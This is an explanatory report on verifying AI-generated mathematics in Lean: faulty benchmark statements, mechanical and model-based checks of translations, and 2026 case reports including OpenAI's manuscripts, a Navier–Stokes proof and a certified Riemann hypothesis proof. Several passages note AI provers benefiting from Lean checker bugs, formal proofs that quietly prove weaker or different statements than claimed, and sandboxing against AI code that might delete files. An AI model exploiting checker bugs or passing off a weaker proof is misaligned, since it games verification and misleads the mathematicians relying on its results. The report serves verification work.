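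Even widely used collections contain faulty statements. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five collections of Lean problems that developers use to test AI provers. The checks covered about 10,000 problems and produced 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases, the software proved that something was wrong, for example by finding a counterexample. Many versions contain copies of the same problems, and some warnings are false alarms, so these numbers don't give an error rate.

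One faulty problem left out a condition the theorem needs, that the vector space has finite dimension. In another, the conditions contradicted each other, so any conclusion would follow from them. Subtraction often caused faults, because Lean evaluates 2 − 3 as 0 when the numbers are natural numbers. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that such faults can raise or lower a prover's score, since some make a problem trivial and others make it impossible.

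### Catching mistranslations

Developers often ask another language model whether a translation is faithful. Meta used this kind of review, among other checks, when it translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean in spring 2026. According to Bastounis and colleagues, Lean users quickly found serious faults. One user examined a book in which Meta had reported translating 56% of the target statements, and couldn't find any accurate translations.

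Stricter reviewers make fewer mistakes of this kind but reject more good translations. Mickus and Petkevičius cite a test in which 17.9% of the statements Gemini 3.8 Flash approved were weakened. GPT-6 Sol approved no weakened statements, but it recognised only 52.4% of the statements that had a full formal version.

*Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) adds mechanical checks to the review by language models. A numerical check evaluates both sides of a formula at sample points. For the identity Γ(s)Γ(1 − s) = π/sin(πs), where Γ is the gamma function, both sides should equal π at s = ½. If the translator had written Γ(1 + s) instead of Γ(1 − s), the left side would be π/2 and the check would fail.

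A vacuity check looks for statements that are true only because their conditions can never be met. The software replaces the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary one and tests whether the same proof still works. If it does, the conditions most likely contradict each other. Mei and Douglas added this check after language models approved a statement about the zeros of certain functions even though its conditions were contradictory.

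They also have one model translate the Lean statement back into English without seeing the original, and another compare the result with the original. A Lean translation must pass every check that applies to it. The table compares this method with a single review by GPT-5.5 on three labelled collections.

| Collection | Wrong among accepted, GPT-5.5 | Wrong among accepted, combined checks | Correct but flagged, GPT-5.5 | Correct but flagged, combined checks |
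|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special functions (FLMF) | 15.7% | 4.8% | 17.6% | 45.1% |
| Graduate mathematics (Beyond Compilation) | 4.4% | 1.9% | 11.4% | 38.4% |
| Undergraduate mathematics (ProofNet) | 14.8% | 9.2% | 8.0% | 14.7% |

The combined method accepted fewer wrong statements in every collection, but it also flagged many more correct ones. That may be a sensible trade for a library, where one wrong statement can undermine every result built on it. It would be less practical for someone who needs a quick verdict on each step of a chain of thought. The extra review by language models may account for part of the improvement.

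Human experts still have to review the difficult flags, and they have confirmed 61 faults among the statements that Beyond Compilation had labelled correct.

The mechanical checks also miss some errors. A numerical check draws its sample points from the range given in the Lean statement, so it would pass the version of √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2 that wrongly requires both numbers to be at least 1. All of these checks examine only the statement of a theorem, so they would also pass the translation of the polynomial proof, where the statement was correct but the argument had changed.

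## Case reports from AI-written mathematics in autumn 2026

In October and November 2026, AI models produced solutions to open mathematical problems faster than people could read them. An open problem has no answer key, so black-box testing is of little use. A search for counterexamples can refute a general claim but can't confirm it. Mathematicians had to read the arguments, check them formally, or both. The cases below are few and famous, so they don't show how often either method fails, and few other fields have such exact standards of correctness.

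### A sign error in 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with results on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

Someone who read only the two dependent papers and took the construction as given might have found nothing wrong with them, because the error was in a single place in another manuscript.

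About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard. The three withdrawn papers had none. Trying to formalise them would probably have exposed the error, because Lean won't accept a proof of a false equation. But the error could also have stayed hidden if the AI had corrected the sign or proved the result another way while translating the papers into Lean.

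Three withdrawals don't give an error rate for the roughly 400 manuscripts without Lean code, because nobody could have read all of those manuscripts carefully in a day.

Buzzard counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code, but for around 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement but not the headline result. OpenAI had never said that the code proved the main theorems. It seems to Buzzard that OpenAI released the files before some of the formalisations were finished.

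He proposes four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof:

- Does the formal statement match the theorem in the paper?
- Does the code compile?
- Does the code prove that statement, and not a similar one?
- Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in Lean?

When Buzzard wrote the post in November, nobody had systematically answered these questions for many of OpenAI's results. He had no reason to think any of the results would fail.

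The first question can be harder than it looks. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. The code compiles, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This kind of mistake does little harm, since nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that weakens the statement but leaves it true, like the extra condition in the √(ab) example, is more dangerous.

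Some statements are also very long. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists every finite group that can't be broken down into smaller ones. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

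The proof is reasonable evidence against some mistakes in the definitions. If a wrong definition had left a real group off the list, that group would be a counterexample and the theorem would be unprovable. But if a definition were so loose that it let extra groups onto the list, the theorem could still be true and provable, though weaker than the one mathematicians mean.

### Two routes to the Navier–Stokes theorem

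The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. OpenAI announced a proof that a solution can "blow up", meaning that a smooth flow stops being smooth after a finite time. It released both a written paper and a Lean proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists "Navier-Stokes forced blowup", in which an outside force acts on the fluid, among formalised theorems.

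The Lean proof establishes the theorem, but Bastounis and colleagues show that it doesn't follow the paper's argument. Their first example concerns a function F that repeats in two directions, like a wallpaper pattern. The paper needs to undo a derivative. Given F, it looks for the function with average zero whose rate of change in the direction (√2 − 1, 1) is F. Call this function N⁻¹F, and let ‖F‖ₘ be the largest value that F or any of its derivatives up to order m reaches. The two versions bound the result as follows, where Cₘ and Kₘ don't depend on F:

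- Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Cₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Kₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

So to control m derivatives of the result, the paper uses four extra derivatives of F and the Lean code uses five.

The four comes from counting powers of |k|. F is a sum of waves, each with a frequency k that is a pair of whole numbers. If the first m + 4 derivatives of F are bounded, its waves shrink at least as fast as |k| to the power −(m + 4). Undoing the derivative can enlarge a wave by a factor of about |k|, and taking m derivatives of the result multiplies it by about |k|ᵐ. Each wave therefore contributes at most about |k|⁻³.

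The number of frequencies at a distance of about r from zero is proportional to r. Together they contribute about r × r⁻³ = 1/r², and the sum of 1/r² over all r is finite, so the bound holds. With only three extra derivatives, the contributions would be about 1/r, whose sum is infinite, so this argument would fail. The Lean code leaves |k|⁻⁴ instead of |k|⁻³, which is faster decay than the argument needs.

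This argument supports the paper's estimate and is short enough for a mathematician to check by reading. Lean's acceptance of the other estimate does not support the paper's, because a bound that uses five derivatives requires more information about F than one that uses four. It is therefore weaker, and could be true even if the stronger bound were false.

The second example is a bound on the effect of pressure, which the paper uses in proving that two solutions must be the same. Let w be the difference between the solutions' velocities. The paper bounds the pressure term using only the size of w within a region. The Lean version also uses how sharply w varies there, and neither bound can simply replace the other. The Lean bound holds at every moment, not just at almost every moment as in the paper.

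The arguments differ too. The paper cites a known theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform. The Lean proof instead uses a simpler fact about the transform, perhaps because it is easier to prove from scratch. The Lean proof therefore does not check whether the paper applied the theorem correctly.

Bastounis and colleagues argue that the written proof needs the same peer review as any other. They say they are not claiming that the paper is wrong.

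They also put their concerns to GPT-6 Astra, which described each discrepancy in a little over three minutes. They called checking the examples by hand "delicate and highly time consuming". They had told the model in their prompts that they suspected a mistranslation, so its agreement alone would be weak evidence, but anyone can compare the formulas. Two examples don't show how much of a very long proof differs, though the Lean code repeats the five-derivative requirement elsewhere.

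Despite the mismatch, anyone who only wants to know whether blow-up can occur can rely on the Lean proof. But a mathematician who wants to use the paper's four-derivative estimate in another proof has to check that step separately.

### Four checks on the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, has real part ½, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

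The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later and answered Buzzard's four questions in order. Human experts check what goes into Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library.

| Question | What might have gone wrong | What the community did |
|---|---|---|
| Is the statement right? | Lean could have checked a weaker claim | Used the statement in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted |
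| Does the code compile? | The files could have contained errors | Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement? | The code could have changed a definition to make the claim easier | Put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and compared it with the proved theorem using two independent tools |
| Is the proof valid? | The proof could have exploited a bug in Lean | Ran the exported proof through Lean's kernel and several other checkers |

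The first check was unusually easy because Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis. The library still lacks the definitions needed for some other famous problems. According to Buzzard's Xena post, a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. Even a good proof of that conjecture would be much harder to certify in a day.

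Torres describes Alpöge's result as a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the ordinary hypothesis to a larger family of functions. The certification covers only the ordinary hypothesis, whose statement in Mathlib has been vetted. Certifying the generalised version would require a separate check of its statement.

Compiling code of this size takes powerful hardware. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory trying to compile it. He told the company that he couldn't say anything about the proof until he had seen it compile, and it gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files.

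The third check is necessary because a theorem's name doesn't guarantee that the theorem has the expected meaning. A library with a theorem called "Riemann hypothesis" might define "zeta function" in a nonstandard way. The comparison tools confirmed that the statement of Alpöge's theorem exactly matched Mathlib's.

The fourth check guards against faults in Lean itself. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that Lean users have long recommended running a proof through several separately written checkers, in the hope that a bug in one won't be in the others. In 2026, AI models became good at finding such bugs, and people found several in a short period, both in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some users worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof. Breitner has not yet seen an agent try this without being asked. The DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proofs that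 relied on an earlier Lean bug don't contradict this, since a model can benefit from a bug without searching for it.

Agreement between separate checkers is strong evidence, but programmers may make the same mistake independently, a weakness Butler and Finelli saw in voting software. Breitner's own checker, con-leche, addresses this more directly. It comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, provided that the standard set theory underlying mathematics is sound. The community used both con-leche and con-ron, a second checker with the same kind of guarantee. All the checkers read an exported file that can't run any code, so nothing hidden in Alpöge's source files could have interfered with them.

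Together, the four checks establish that the Riemann hypothesis is true. None of them required anyone to follow the argument. Reading it step by step would hardly have been possible, because the code would take more than six months to read at one line per second without a break.

The checks don't show why the hypothesis is true or which ideas in the proof are new. Torres reports that the mathematician Terence Tao ranked three AI-assisted results announced that day by how "digested" they were, and placed this one as the least digested. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it to take years to distil the ideas. A written summary would help, but Bastounis and colleagues point out that when a Lean proof is translated back into ordinary language, someone has to check that the new text is faithful to the proof.

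Most AI results won't get this much scrutiny. Dozens of volunteers with powerful machines worked on this one within a day because it was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The Lean code in OpenAI's October release had been public for over a month when Buzzard noted that many of the tests still hadn't been done.

### A written proof of the same hypothesis

On the day Alpöge released his code, Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo. Masullo, who had written it without AI, was also trying to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis. According to Torres, Vakil had planned to wait another year before posting the draft, and the mathematician Brian Conrad had already spent months on it.

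About eight hours after the post went up, Vakil updated it to say that readers had reported problems in the proof, "identified with the assistance of different AI models". Here AI was used to check a person's proof by ordinary step inspection. This required a readable proof, but no formal statement or 96-core machine.

The speed is impressive, but the reported problems have not yet been confirmed as errors. In Kong and colleagues' tests, even GPT-5.5 rejected some valid proofs and sometimes rejected invalid ones for the wrong reason. A checker also has far more chances to raise a false alarm in a 940-page draft than in the proofs used in those tests. The reports would be more convincing if different models had independently found the same gap. Confirmation by Masullo or another expert would be the strongest evidence, though even a real gap might be repairable.

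Conrad may already have had doubts about some of the same passages, and many people with several models can cover 940 pages faster than one reader can, so it would also be wrong to conclude that the models outdid him.

Because Alpöge's proof is correct, Masullo's draft reaches a true conclusion, at least for the ordinary Riemann hypothesis. A check of the conclusion alone would therefore pass the draft, even if its argument is wrong. Having an AI system formalise the draft might not show whether the original argument is sound either, since the system could replace a faulty passage with a sound one or use Alpöge's theorem. Someone still has to read the steps to find out whether Masullo has a second proof.
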